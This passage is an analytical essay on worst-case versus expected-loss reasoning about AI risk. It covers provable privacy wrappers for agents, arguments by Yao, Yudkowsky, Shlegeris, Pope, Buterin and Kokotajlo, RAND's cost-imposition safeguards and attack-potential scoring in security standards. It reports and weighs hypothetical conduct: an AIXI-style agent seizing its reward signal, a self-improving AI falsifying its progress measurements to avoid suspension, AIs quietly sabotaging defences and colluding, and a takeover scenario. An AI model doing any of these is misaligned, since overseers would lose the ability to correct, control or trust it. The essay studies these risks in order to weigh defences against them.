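This test is demanding because an answer can reveal data it doesn't contain. Suppose Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either figure, but which one she gets reveals whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. The wrapper therefore tracks every item the model has read and, by default, encrypts the answer so that only someone allowed to see all of those items can open it.

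Karthikeyan and colleagues tried the system on 914 invented scenarios. The agents did the task correctly in about 84% of them and leaked no data in any. In twelve scenarios modelled on real data thefts, the agents never did the task correctly, but the data stayed private. The absence of leaks in 914 trials is weak support for a claim about every possible attack. Even if future requests resembled the test scenarios, that result would be compatible with a leak rate of about 0.3%, and attackers have no reason to stick to those scenarios. The guarantee comes from the proof, and the trials mainly show that the programmers implemented the design correctly. Karthikeyan and colleagues make a similar point about other people's benchmarks.

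The proof assumes that the adversary controls the model but can't alter the wrapper, steal keys or break the encryption. It also requires someone to have labelled every private item beforehand with the people who may see it. If a label is missing, the system stops with an error, but a wrong label would presumably send the data to the wrong person. The proof guarantees only privacy, so an adversary who wants a hospital to work from the wrong patient's file might well succeed.

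### The argument against averages

To make its proof general, AgentCrypt assumes that an adversary controls the model. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that a sufficiently capable AI will itself be the adversary, and that its average behaviour will then be weak evidence about whether it is safe.

Yao starts with quicksort, a popular program that sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it around one of its items. Sorting a million items takes about 28 million comparisons if they are in random order and about 500 billion if they are in the worst order. Programmers rarely worry about the worst order because it hardly ever comes up. Yao thinks such rarity is no longer reassuring with advanced AI. An advanced AI system is a powerful optimiser, which searches for whatever best achieves its objective. If that objective conflicts with what people want, the system will look for the rare situations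 in which its restrictions fail, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". Greater capability makes failures more serious and makes the system better at finding these situations. The system might also behave well in tests and badly afterwards, which would make its average test results misleading.

An adversary can make an average useless, as Quicksort shows. If the program always splits a list around the first item, a list that is already in order is the worst case. Anyone who knows the rule can supply such a list every time, so the average over random orders doesn't help. A well-known repair is to split around an item chosen at random. The expected number of comparisons is then about 28 million for every order, because an attacker who controls the list still can't control the program's random choices. Averages therefore remain useful for anything the adversary can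 neither choose nor predict.

How misleading an average is when a system optimises also depends on how many actions the system can search. Suppose a restriction fails for one action in a billion. A system that acts at random will almost never find that action. If it can first simulate a thousand actions, even a blind search has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and with a billion simulated actions the chance is 63%. An intelligent search would do better. Yao's conclusion follows for a system with no capability bound, but for today's systems someone would have to measure the bound.

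The argument also depends on intent, since it applies only "when" a system pursues objectives that conflict with human values. Whether to expect that is a separate dispute, which Yao's theorems can't settle because they rest on the stated assumption that an AI counts as safe only if someone has proved that it will not cause a catastrophe on any possible input. The theorems describe how hard it would be to meet this worst-case standard, so the case for adopting it has to come from elsewhere.

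The worst case can also be taken over the systems being checked. Yao argues that verifying safety is "coNP-complete", which means roughly that no known method is fast for every system. But developers choose which system to build, and they can pick a design that is easy to check, as Karthikeyan and colleagues did when they put the guarantee in a simple wrapper rather than in the model. Yao allows for something like this, and lists three ways forward, one of which is to limit an AI's capability so that verification stays feasible. The choice of system might become adversarial too if a deceptive AI helped to design its own successor, but that is a further assumption.

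Yao even uses an average to show how strict the standard must be. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and errs once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days, which Yao considers far too often. The calculation assumes a steady average error rate.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof that helps to show how a limit on the largest error can replace an average. Suppose developers score an AI's plans automatically, and the score of every plan the AI could choose is within 5 points of the plan's true value. The best plan is worth 80, so its score is at least 75. The AI picks the plan with the highest score, which must also be at least 75, so that plan's true value is at least 70. However hard the AI optimises, the developers lose at most 10 points, or twice the largest error. If the scores are within 5 points only on average across the tested plans,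 there is no such limit, since the AI may pick a plan precisely because its score is far too high.

A capable optimiser makes an average over test cases weak evidence, but a bound that covers every case still holds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that even this bound does not guarantee safety if the scoring leaves out something critical.

### Minimax and expected loss

People who agree about the attackers still have to choose a defence. Suppose defence A costs $1,000 and stops everyone except a top attacker, who causes a loss of $100,000. Defence B costs $10,000 and stops everyone. The probability that a top attacker turns up is q.

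| | No top attacker | Top attacker | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 1 | 101 | 1 + 100q |
| Defence B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The minimax rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is B, because 10 is less than 101. Expected loss weighs each outcome by its probability, and it is lower for A if 1 + 100q is less than 10, which means q is below 9%. Both calculations use a worst-case assumption about strategy, which is that the top attacker always finds the way through A. Only expected loss takes into account how likely such an attacker is to exist and to take an interest.

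Ignoring that probability can be expensive. If B cost 100, a defender using minimax would still pick it, because 100 is less than 101. If the defender thought the chance of a top attacker was one in a million, they would be paying 99 extra to avoid an expected loss of 0.0001.

If the loss rises from 100 to 10,000 and the price of B returns to 10, expected loss favours A only while 1 + 10,000q is less than 10, so the threshold falls from 9% to 0.09%. A defender who puts the chance of a top attacker at 1% would choose A when the loss is 100 and B when it is 10,000. She reaches the worst-case answer without using a worst-case rule, because the loss is so large. Some apparent disputes about method may therefore be about the size of the loss.

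When the possible loss is enormous, the expected-loss formula still applies, but its answer depends on a probability that people can only guess. At a loss of 10 billion, the threshold is about one in a billion. A is the better choice if the chance of an attack is one in a trillion, and B is better if it is one in a hundred million. For an unprecedented attack, nobody can tell from evidence whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

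### When nobody knows the probability

The statistician Abraham Wald developed minimax in the 1940s as a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown, so it needs no estimate of q. But a defender who can't give an exact probability usually knows something about it, and under minimax she can't use that knowledge.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule that uses a range of probabilities. The defender lists the probabilities she considers plausible, works out each option's expected loss under each one, and chooses the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. With the original loss of 100, suppose she thinks that q lies between 1% and 5%. The highest expected loss for A is then 6, and she chooses A. If her range is 1% to 20%, the highest expected loss for A is 21, and she chooses B. If the range is a single value, the rule is the same as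 minimizing ordinary expected loss, and if it runs from 0 to 100%, the rule gives the same answer as minimax.

The dispute is then about the top of the range, because the bottom makes no difference to the choice here. Someone who thinks q might be anything from 0 to 20% chooses the same defence as someone who is sure it is 20%. A critic can push any defender towards B by insisting that a higher probability is still plausible, but the critic must at least name a figure and justify it.

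If the range is based on past experience, its top can be too low. Suppose a company uses defence A at 500 similar sites, the loss from a top attacker is 10,000, and each site has a 0.1% chance of meeting one in a year. The true expected loss per site is 11, which makes A slightly worse than B. But there is a 61% chance that no site meets a top attacker that year, in which case the company's records will show an average loss of 1. Statisticians call losses fat-tailed when rare, very large ones make up much of the total. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that work on AI safety faces this problem and should limit the probability and size of the worst outcomes. Its model is nuclear regulation, which requires backup systems and several layers of defence and does not judge a plant by its expected outcome. Nuclear regulators do use probabilities, however, and explicitly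 analyse how uncertain those probabilities are, so their approach is closer to Gilboa and Schmeidler's than to Wald's.

So far we have assumed that B stops every top attacker, but few real defences are that reliable. Suppose instead that it stops 99 of every 100, and that the loss from a successful attack is 10,000. The worst outcome is now 10,010 with B and 10,001 with A, so a defender using minimax would choose A, which stops no top attackers. If the chance of meeting one is 1%, the expected loss is 101 with A and only 11 with B. Minimax is no longer a way to tell a good defence from a bad one once the defender considers an adversary who might beat both. Against a superintelligence that nothing can stop, a defender using minimax would spend nothing on defence, or would choose not to build the system if that were an option.

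## Why AI-risk writers assume the strongest adversary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes three levels of security in *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a reference site about AI. The first stops your little brother from reading your files, the second stops major governments from reading them, and the third stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants. Yudkowsky reasons about governments in terms of cost. With great effort, he writes, you can make your files so hard to read over the internet that a government has to pay someone to break into your home. He considers security against a superintelligence unobtainable, and wants developers to try instead to build an AI that does not want to hurt anyone.

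He has several reasons for giving up the cost argument at that point, and some are much stronger than others.

### Searching for rare failures

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make the program misbehave. That is one in 10²³⁰⁰, so a computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program may be able to work one out.

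Yudkowsky adds that an AI can cause the same problem without a hostile search, by looking for the highest possible score on a harmless-sounding task. The example on Arbital is AIXI, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an AI that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the AI's makers would train it by controlling the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could collect more reward by taking control of the signal.

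This argument doesn't show that every search succeeds. Attackers know that a 128-digit binary key exists, but they don't find it, because a wrong key gives them no hint about the right one.

Hints can come from unexpected places, however. Arbital describes a builder who keeps a 20-character password on a machine in a fortress, in a room with twelve locks. He has proved that the program replies only "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to any other. But the program checks each guess one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords of 20 lower-case letters. An attacker who times the replies needs at most 26 guesses for each position, or 520 in all, each repeated many times to average out network delays. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the wording of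 the replies, not their timing.

### Seven keys to one file

The phrase "security mindset" comes from *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (Schneier, 2008), which describes the mindset as a habit of thinking about how things can be made to fail.

As an example, Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

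Yudkowsky divides this habit into two skills. The easier one, which he calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each of them. The harder one is removing assumptions from the argument that a system is safe.

His main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the computer. To be safer, he could encrypt that key too and hide a second one, and so on up to seven keys. But an attacker who has read both the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and will read the other keys the same way. The extra code for hiding keys may even contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

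The same problem affects any stack of defences. Suppose that a system has five layers and each stops 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through all five is

**0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000**

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the layers share a flaw which lets an attacker past all of them. The chance that an attack succeeds becomes

**0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01, or about 1 in 100**

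which is a thousand times worse. Another five layers would cut the independent part to one in ten billion and leave the total at about 1 in 100. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would halve the total.

Yudkowsky's solution for the password file is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The system no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. Yudkowsky would still restrict access to the file as a second line of defence, but he objects to relying on a series of weak layers, such as twenty home-made codes that an amateur applies in sequence and an NSA intern breaks in an afternoon.

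He is right that the layers' failure rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. But how far real layers share flaws is an empirical question, and a guard, a cipher and an alarm probably have less in common than seven keys on one disk. A single strong barrier can also contain a mistake, and if the chance of that is 2%, the barrier is a worse choice than the five layers with their 1% chance of a shared flaw.

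### Designs that do not depend on a guess

Yudkowsky applies the same approach to an AI that improves itself. He once suggested measuring how fast such a system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough while running overnight. The person he was talking to thought such rapid progress was unlikely, and Yudkowsky answered that it "shouldn't be your job to guess" how fast the AI might improve. He thinks developers should have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, so that they are safe whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond. For the same reason, he wants an AI to use only methods that an operator has approved. An operator who has to forbid dangerous methods one by one may be too slow.

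Arbital gives a more extreme version, the Omni Test, which asks whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, Yudkowsky thinks the developers have built the wrong AI, even if it is too weak to do harm today. He compares this to a space probe whose software would crash if all the planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the bug without asking how likely that was, because the software isn't supposed to crash.

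The self-suspending AI is safe at any speed only if its measurements of improvement are accurate, and an AI that wanted to keep running might falsify them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the system has to work as intended. The design therefore protects developers much better from a fast AI than from a hostile one, which is why he considers it so important to build an AI that passes the Omni Test.

Cost is another difficulty. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that some proposals for controlling AI would make it a hundred times as expensive, so developers would probably not adopt them. A more cautious design can then replace one way of failing with another. Unlike a space agency, which can delay a launch to fix an unlikely bug, an AI company may feel that it can't wait if its competitors don't.

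Yudkowsky does accept limits on an attacker when someone has stated and checked them. He suggests that a designer write down the plain facts a system's safety depends on. For a login page, these might be that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (about 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities) and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The designer then asks why she believes the second statement. Perhaps the system accepts one guess per second on each connection, and she expects an attack to last less than a month and use fewer than 300,000 connections. Within those limits, an attacker could make just under 800 billion guesses and would have a less than 0.1% chance of finding a given password.

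These are capability bounds, and writing them down shows where they might fail. One reader, a former security consultant, noted that a thief who steals the file of hashes can test guesses on his own computer, where the website's limits do not apply. At a billion guesses a second, he would make a trillion in about 17 minutes and try all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in 13 days. The designer would then need longer passwords or a slower hash, and she can calculate how long or how slow, but nobody can yet make the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

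### Replies to "that's far-fetched"

People who plan for the worst do not always have the same reason.

 

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) separates several of these reasons because each calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | The action would be strange, but a powerful search is selecting for actions like it |
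| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | It isn't far-fetched, and we should discuss how common bad outcomes are |
| You want a solution that works in general | It may be unlikely, but whatever solves the hard case should also work in easier ones |
| Your effort matters most if things go badly | It is unlikely, but it is where extra work makes the most difference |
| Many unlikely things could each cause disaster | This one probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing |

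He also mentions people's general tendency to be too optimistic about their plans.

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody is listening, because a method that is private under constant surveillance is also private without it. This reasoning fails if the hard case has no solution. Yudkowsky thinks there is no way to contain a hostile superintelligence, so he can't recommend containment research on the grounds that it would also cover easier cases.

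The argument about where effort matters most can favour optimistic assumptions. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at both ends and steeply in the middle. A little extra progress then raises the chance of success p in proportion to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the same work achieves about 25 times as much at 50%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for a worse world than she expects, and someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain should prepare for a better one.

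Shlegeris gives an example of an individually unlikely disaster, in which a terrorist joins the people labelling an AI's training data and corrupts the data. He guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible as this one. If each had a 0.5% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 39%.

Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits with the idea, distinguishes reasons to believe things will go badly from reasons to work on the cases where they do. Optimisation and a predominance of bad outcomes are reasons to believe this. A cryptographer's imaginary eavesdropper is only a reason to work on a problem, not evidence that anyone is listening. Writers who switch between the two kinds of reason can end up treating a useful research assumption as a forecast.

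### Training does not look for gaps

Shlegeris wrote his essay after noticing that he had confused two of these reasons. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with its developers', would search for gaps in its restrictions. Developers mostly train models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights by small amounts to improve its score. SGD may produce a dangerous model, but it doesn't search for such gaps or for ways to make the model dangerous.

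If a misaligned AI has ten ways to escape and its developers block nine, they have achieved very little, because the AI can use the tenth. Ruling out most of the dangerous models that training might produce is more useful, because the risk depends on how common those models are. Suppose that training is equally likely to produce any of 100 models, ten of them dangerous. If the developers rule out nine of the dangerous ones, the chance of ending up with a dangerous model falls from 10% to 1 in 91, or about 1.1%.

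In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a related case against applying intuitions from computer security to machine learning. He argues that machine learning behaves unlike other software, since a neural network will usually work well after developers double its size, while extra code in an ordinary program can cause strange errors. Supporters of his view add that changing one binary digit can crash a program, whereas removing some of a network's weights at random does little damage.

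Critics replied that neural networks do fail when somebody searches for failures. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network misread a handwritten digit, and Go programs that play better than any human have lost to simple strategies that exploit their weaknesses. Both sides are right about their own examples, but withstanding random damage, like surviving a billion random inputs, is little evidence that a network would withstand a deliberate search for failures.

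Pope's stronger point is that developers trying to give an AI good values usually face no intelligence looking for flaws in their method. He agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. His critics answered that training still searches for a model that scores well on whatever the developers reward. If few of the possible rewards and training datasets lead to a safe AI, developers need a security mindset to choose among them.

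The disagreement is then about how common safe models are. A test that is fairly reassuring when most models are safe can be almost worthless when nearly all are dangerous. Suppose that a test passes every safe model and catches 90% of the dangerous ones. If 10% of the models that training might produce are dangerous, about 1.1% of those that pass will be dangerous. If 99.9% are dangerous, 99% of those that pass will be dangerous.

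Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for the pessimistic view. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who mostly care about other things. Pope objects that evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, through genes that influence how a brain learns, while developers train the whole system directly. Evolution does show that a search can produce a mind with aims other than the one it was selected for. But it is a single case, and its resemblance to SGD is disputed, so it can't establish whether the share of dangerous models is 10% or 99.9%.

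A commenter on Arbital makes a similar distinction. The commenter thinks the assumption that a system built to maximise something may do it extremely well is easy to defend, but that it is much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence.

### Schneier's case against worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, published two years after his essay on the security mindset, Schneier (2010) criticised people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He was writing about terrorism and airport security.

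The two essays are compatible. In the earlier one, Schneier describes a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and realised that a thief could do the same. He admires her for noticing. Whether the dealership should change its procedure is a separate question, and he wonders about its liability and insurance. After someone with the security mindset finds a weakness, they still need to estimate costs and benefits to decide whether to fix it.

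One of Schneier's four objections is that worst-case thinking considers only half of the balance between costs and benefits, because it concentrates on extreme but improbable risks. The objection is weaker against an adversary that optimises, which may pick exactly the action that would be improbable by chance. But Schneier made it knowing that terrorists also look for gaps. The probability that the adversary exists still matters too, although minimax ignores it. A company that spends its whole safety budget on defending against a superintelligence it may never build will have no money left to stop the criminals who are already trying to steal its model.

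Schneier also objects that worst-case thinkers demand proof that the worst case is impossible. But in the same essay, he says that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it. At an airport, the change is usually a new security measure. With AI, it is the new, more capable system, so Schneier's rule puts the burden on the company that wants to build it. The company would only have to give good reasons, not prove that nothing can go wrong.

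The objection that applies most fully to AI is that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear plant might melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and collapse. Likewise, a company that races to build a superintelligence might lose control of it, but if the company holds back, a less careful rival might build one first. Imagining the worst case doesn't help anyone choose between these policies, because both could end in disaster. It can still help with a narrower question, such as whether a particular restriction would hold.

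Schneier's remaining complaint is that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" by replacing what people know with what they can imagine. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They write that it relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The complaint is fair if someone uses ignorance to support a confident forecast. Not knowing how capable an AI will become is a good reason to avoid a design that depends on the answer, but it does little to justify certainty that the AI will defeat every other design.

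### Defenders with AI of their own

Worst-case arguments about a superintelligence often assume that the rest of the world stays as it is today. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes that assumption in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. In its pessimistic ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of much of the world's economy. In 2030 it secretly infects most people with engineered diseases, triggers the diseases with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones.

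Buterin notes that in this world medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people are no better at defending themselves. He thinks cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce it 18-fold. Each case of a disease as contagious as measles, which might otherwise lead to fifteen more, would then lead to fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

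He does not expect people to win such a war cleanly, but he hopes that an AI already in a powerful position would not risk an attack that might partly fail. This is a cost-to-attack argument about a superintelligence, and the break-even condition for attacks shows that it depends on the AI having much to lose. Suppose the AI controls nine tenths of the world's resources, would gain the last tenth by killing everyone, and would lose everything if it failed. Ignoring other downsides, it would need a 90% chance of success. But if it expected people to shut it down anyway, it would have little to lose by attacking, and a much lower chance might be enough.

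Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario. But he doubts that anyone would be able to prepare. In his scenario, the leading companies' AIs are all misaligned by the time of the attack and have absorbed or undermined their rivals. The second-strongest AI is then either another enemy or too far behind, and he fears even a six-month lead would be decisive. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied in the comments that six months might not matter much because installing physical equipment around the world takes years.

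Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, raised the problem that people would get their defences from the same AIs they needed protection from. Those AIs could do poor work on the defences that mattered most. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the best defences themselves, and treating it as a warning if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo thought that an AI could have innocent-looking reasons for its choices, and that its developers would never agree that it was sabotaging them.

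Buterin's argument, like the case for layered defenses, depends on the defenders not failing together. Suppose three companies have AIs of similar strength, and each AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, there is a 12.5% chance that all three are misaligned. If the companies use the same training methods and make the same mistake, that chance could be as high as 50%. Demski expects that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs on similar data in similar ways. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, adds that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people and divide the proceeds, although others thought that one of them might make a deal with people instead.

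The three measures against disease also multiply to 18 only if they fail independently. A saboteur who controlled a company that supplied both the filters and the sensors could disable them together. Buterin himself lists conditions of this kind: local authorities must control their own security, the AI must not be able to hack all of them at once, and it must not persuade everyone that defence is unnecessary.

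Buterin is hopeful about defending against hacking because developers could use capable AI to find bugs in their software before releasing it, and against persuasion because people could use their own AIs to check what they are told. Yudkowsky replied, without having read Buterin's post, that defences rarely arrive in time. He noted that chatbots had already drawn some users into delusions, and that nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it.

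Buterin has shown that the outcome depends on how far behind the other AIs are and whom they serve, as well as on how powerful the strongest AI is. Kokotajlo has shown that a defender can't count on other AIs to help. Neither has evidence about how large the strongest AI's advantage would be, and both say that slower development would give defenders more time.

### Making a superintelligence pay

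Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, researchers at the think tank RAND, apply the cost argument to a superintelligence without assuming that friendly AIs will help. Their paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* proposes "deliberate cost imposition" on such an adversary. They do not expect perfect defence, but they hypothesize that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits.

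In one example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As Alice and Bob assume a more capable AIvan, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers and finally use a one-time pad. With each step, AIvan needs more time, computing power or energy, and someone is more likely to notice the attack. These measure the difficulty of an attack better than dollars do, since a dollar budget means little for an AI. However, detecting an attack helps only if people can still respond to it.

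Intelligence does have limits. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties about atoms can grow until they make the motion of large objects unpredictable. Measurements can never be perfectly precise, so no amount of intelligence removes this limit. The limit would hinder a plan that depended on predicting a long chain of events more than it would hinder an attacker who could watch what happened and adjust.

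Yudkowsky and Soares can accept such limits and still expect people to lose. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and that a strong lead in one or two abilities may be enough for a decisive advantage. They may be right, but speed alone does not get a mind past every defence. A one-time pad hides a message equally well however fast the reader thinks. AIvan would have to get the message another way, such as by persuading Bob to reveal it.

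Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that a system can require several people to approve an action. If AIvan had a 10% chance of persuading each of five guards, and the guards decided independently, its chance of persuading all five would be 1 in 100,000. But a convincing forged order from their commander might persuade all of them at once.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to the RAND proposal, supports using several guards but doubts many of the other safeguards, some of which human attackers have already defeated. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached computers that had no connection to the internet. The response also points out that replacing and retesting safeguards could take years, which is too slow if AI improves quickly.

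Its most serious objection is that an AI might not care about Alice's message if it could kill 1% of the world's population and frighten the rest into submission. To prevent that, people would have to protect weapons, water supplies, power stations, self-driving cars and anything else that could cause that many deaths. A physical limit that secures one of these does not protect the others. The response still favours trying, because better-protected infrastructure would help against any dangerous AI, including an open model that a criminal had altered.

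## How security standards decide which attacker to plan for

An engineer has to decide which attackers her product should resist, even while AI-risk writers and their critics disagree about superintelligence. Her customers will want to know what she decided. Security standards provide a procedure for making this decision. Each standard sets the most capable attacker a product must resist, somewhere between an amateur and an intelligence agency, and that choice needs a reason.

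### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. A laboratory looks for ways to break the product and scores how hard each is. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calls this score the attack potential and calculates it from five factors.

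| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets known to a few employees |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for a month of access or 100 samples |
| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment |

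A total of up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and anything above that is Beyond High. The easiest attack that works determines the result, much as the cheapest branch does in Schneier's attack trees.

Suppose an expert wants to open a hotel's electronic locks. She buys three of the same kind, studies them for ten weeks with specialised radio equipment, and learns how to open any room in a minute. Then suppose an amateur does the same with the help of an AI model, which supplies the expertise and cuts the work to five days.

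| Factor | Expert alone | Points | Amateur with AI | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Ten weeks | 10 | Five days | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the lock | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | High | 21 | Basic | 6 |

The expert's attack requires High attack potential, so the lock can't earn the top rating. If nobody finds an easier attack, its maker can still claim that it resists Moderate attackers. The amateur's attack requires only Basic potential, so the same lock fails at every level. Either change alone would have lowered the rating. Without the points for expertise the total is 15, and with an expert who needs only five days it is 12.

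These figures are invented but not extreme. The Anthropic engineers who got a working attack overnight without security training would score zero for both time and expertise.

The tables have no row for AI, so an evaluator would have to decide how to classify the model. The rating of a hotel lock could then depend on which customers the AI developer accepts. If anyone can rent the model, it is standard equipment and adds no points. If the developer offers it only to selected organisations, it fits the definition of bespoke equipment, which includes tools whose distribution is controlled. The equipment score would rise from 4 to 7 and the total to 9, one point short of Enhanced-Basic.

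Speeding up an attack can also make it possible when the method had ruled it out. The method counts an attack as impossible if it takes longer than the time available, for example if finding a key takes two weeks and the owner changes the key every week. If AI cuts the two weeks to three days, the attack becomes possible and may get a very low score.

### What the score leaves out

The score measures how hard an attack is, not whether anyone will want to carry it out. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board discusses motivation at length but gives it no points, and notes that it is hard to turn into a probability of attack. Motivation matters earlier, when the maker considers what the product protects and chooses a level to aim for.

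A certificate therefore combines both kinds of argument, as the jeweller did with her TL-30 safe. The maker chooses a level based on who is likely to attack, and the laboratory tests the worst-case claim that nobody below that level can succeed by any method. Evaluators are not allowed to assume that the attacker will follow a particular route, but they can only test the routes they think of, so the certificate supports the claim without proving it.

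Attackers above the threshold do not affect the verdict. A product can receive the highest rating even if the laboratory knows of a weakness in it, as long as exploiting that weakness would take at least 25 points. The evaluator records the weakness as a residual vulnerability.

The Board says that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different products. Adding them together also treats different kinds of effort as equivalent at fixed rates, which is hard to justify. For example, a second month of work adds three points, and so does obtaining documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement, even though those documents may be easy for one attacker to get and impossible for another.

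Rules for particular products refine the method. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives separate scores for discovering an attack and for repeating it, because the discoverer may publish instructions. It also divides unattended working time by three, since a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person eight. Twenty-four hours of work by one unattended AI agent would therefore count as one working day. The work of a thousand agents running in parallel for the same 24 hours might also count as one day, because the rule measures how long the work takes, not how many machines do it.

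Jeremy O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, describes other problems from inside an industry body that certifies secure chips. Laboratories assess more complicated devices using a version of the score designed for smartcards, because they lack alternatives. Many smartcards share a secret key, so extracting one key can compromise a whole class of cards. Newer devices often have their own individual keys, so extracting one harms a single owner unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack on other devices. For these devices, the cost of the thousandth attack may matter more than the cost of the first.

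O'Donoghue's slides list agentic AI as a new topic in estimating how long an attack takes. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the international standards committee responsible for the methodology, has also started a project on attack potential for deep learning, the technique behind current AI models.

### Describing the attacker

Other standards classify attackers instead of scoring individual attacks. IEC 62443, which covers industrial control systems such as those in power stations, has four security levels. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple methods, few resources, general skills and little motivation. Level 3 attackers have sophisticated methods, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control. Level 4 attackers have the same kinds of methods and skills, but with extensive resources and high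 motivation. The plant's owner chooses a target level for each part of the plant.

These descriptions assume that skill, resources and motivation rise together. A bored teenager with a capable AI model might have the skills of Level 3 and the motivation of Level 2. An owner who chose Level 2 because nobody had a strong reason to attack the plant would have underestimated the teenager's skills.

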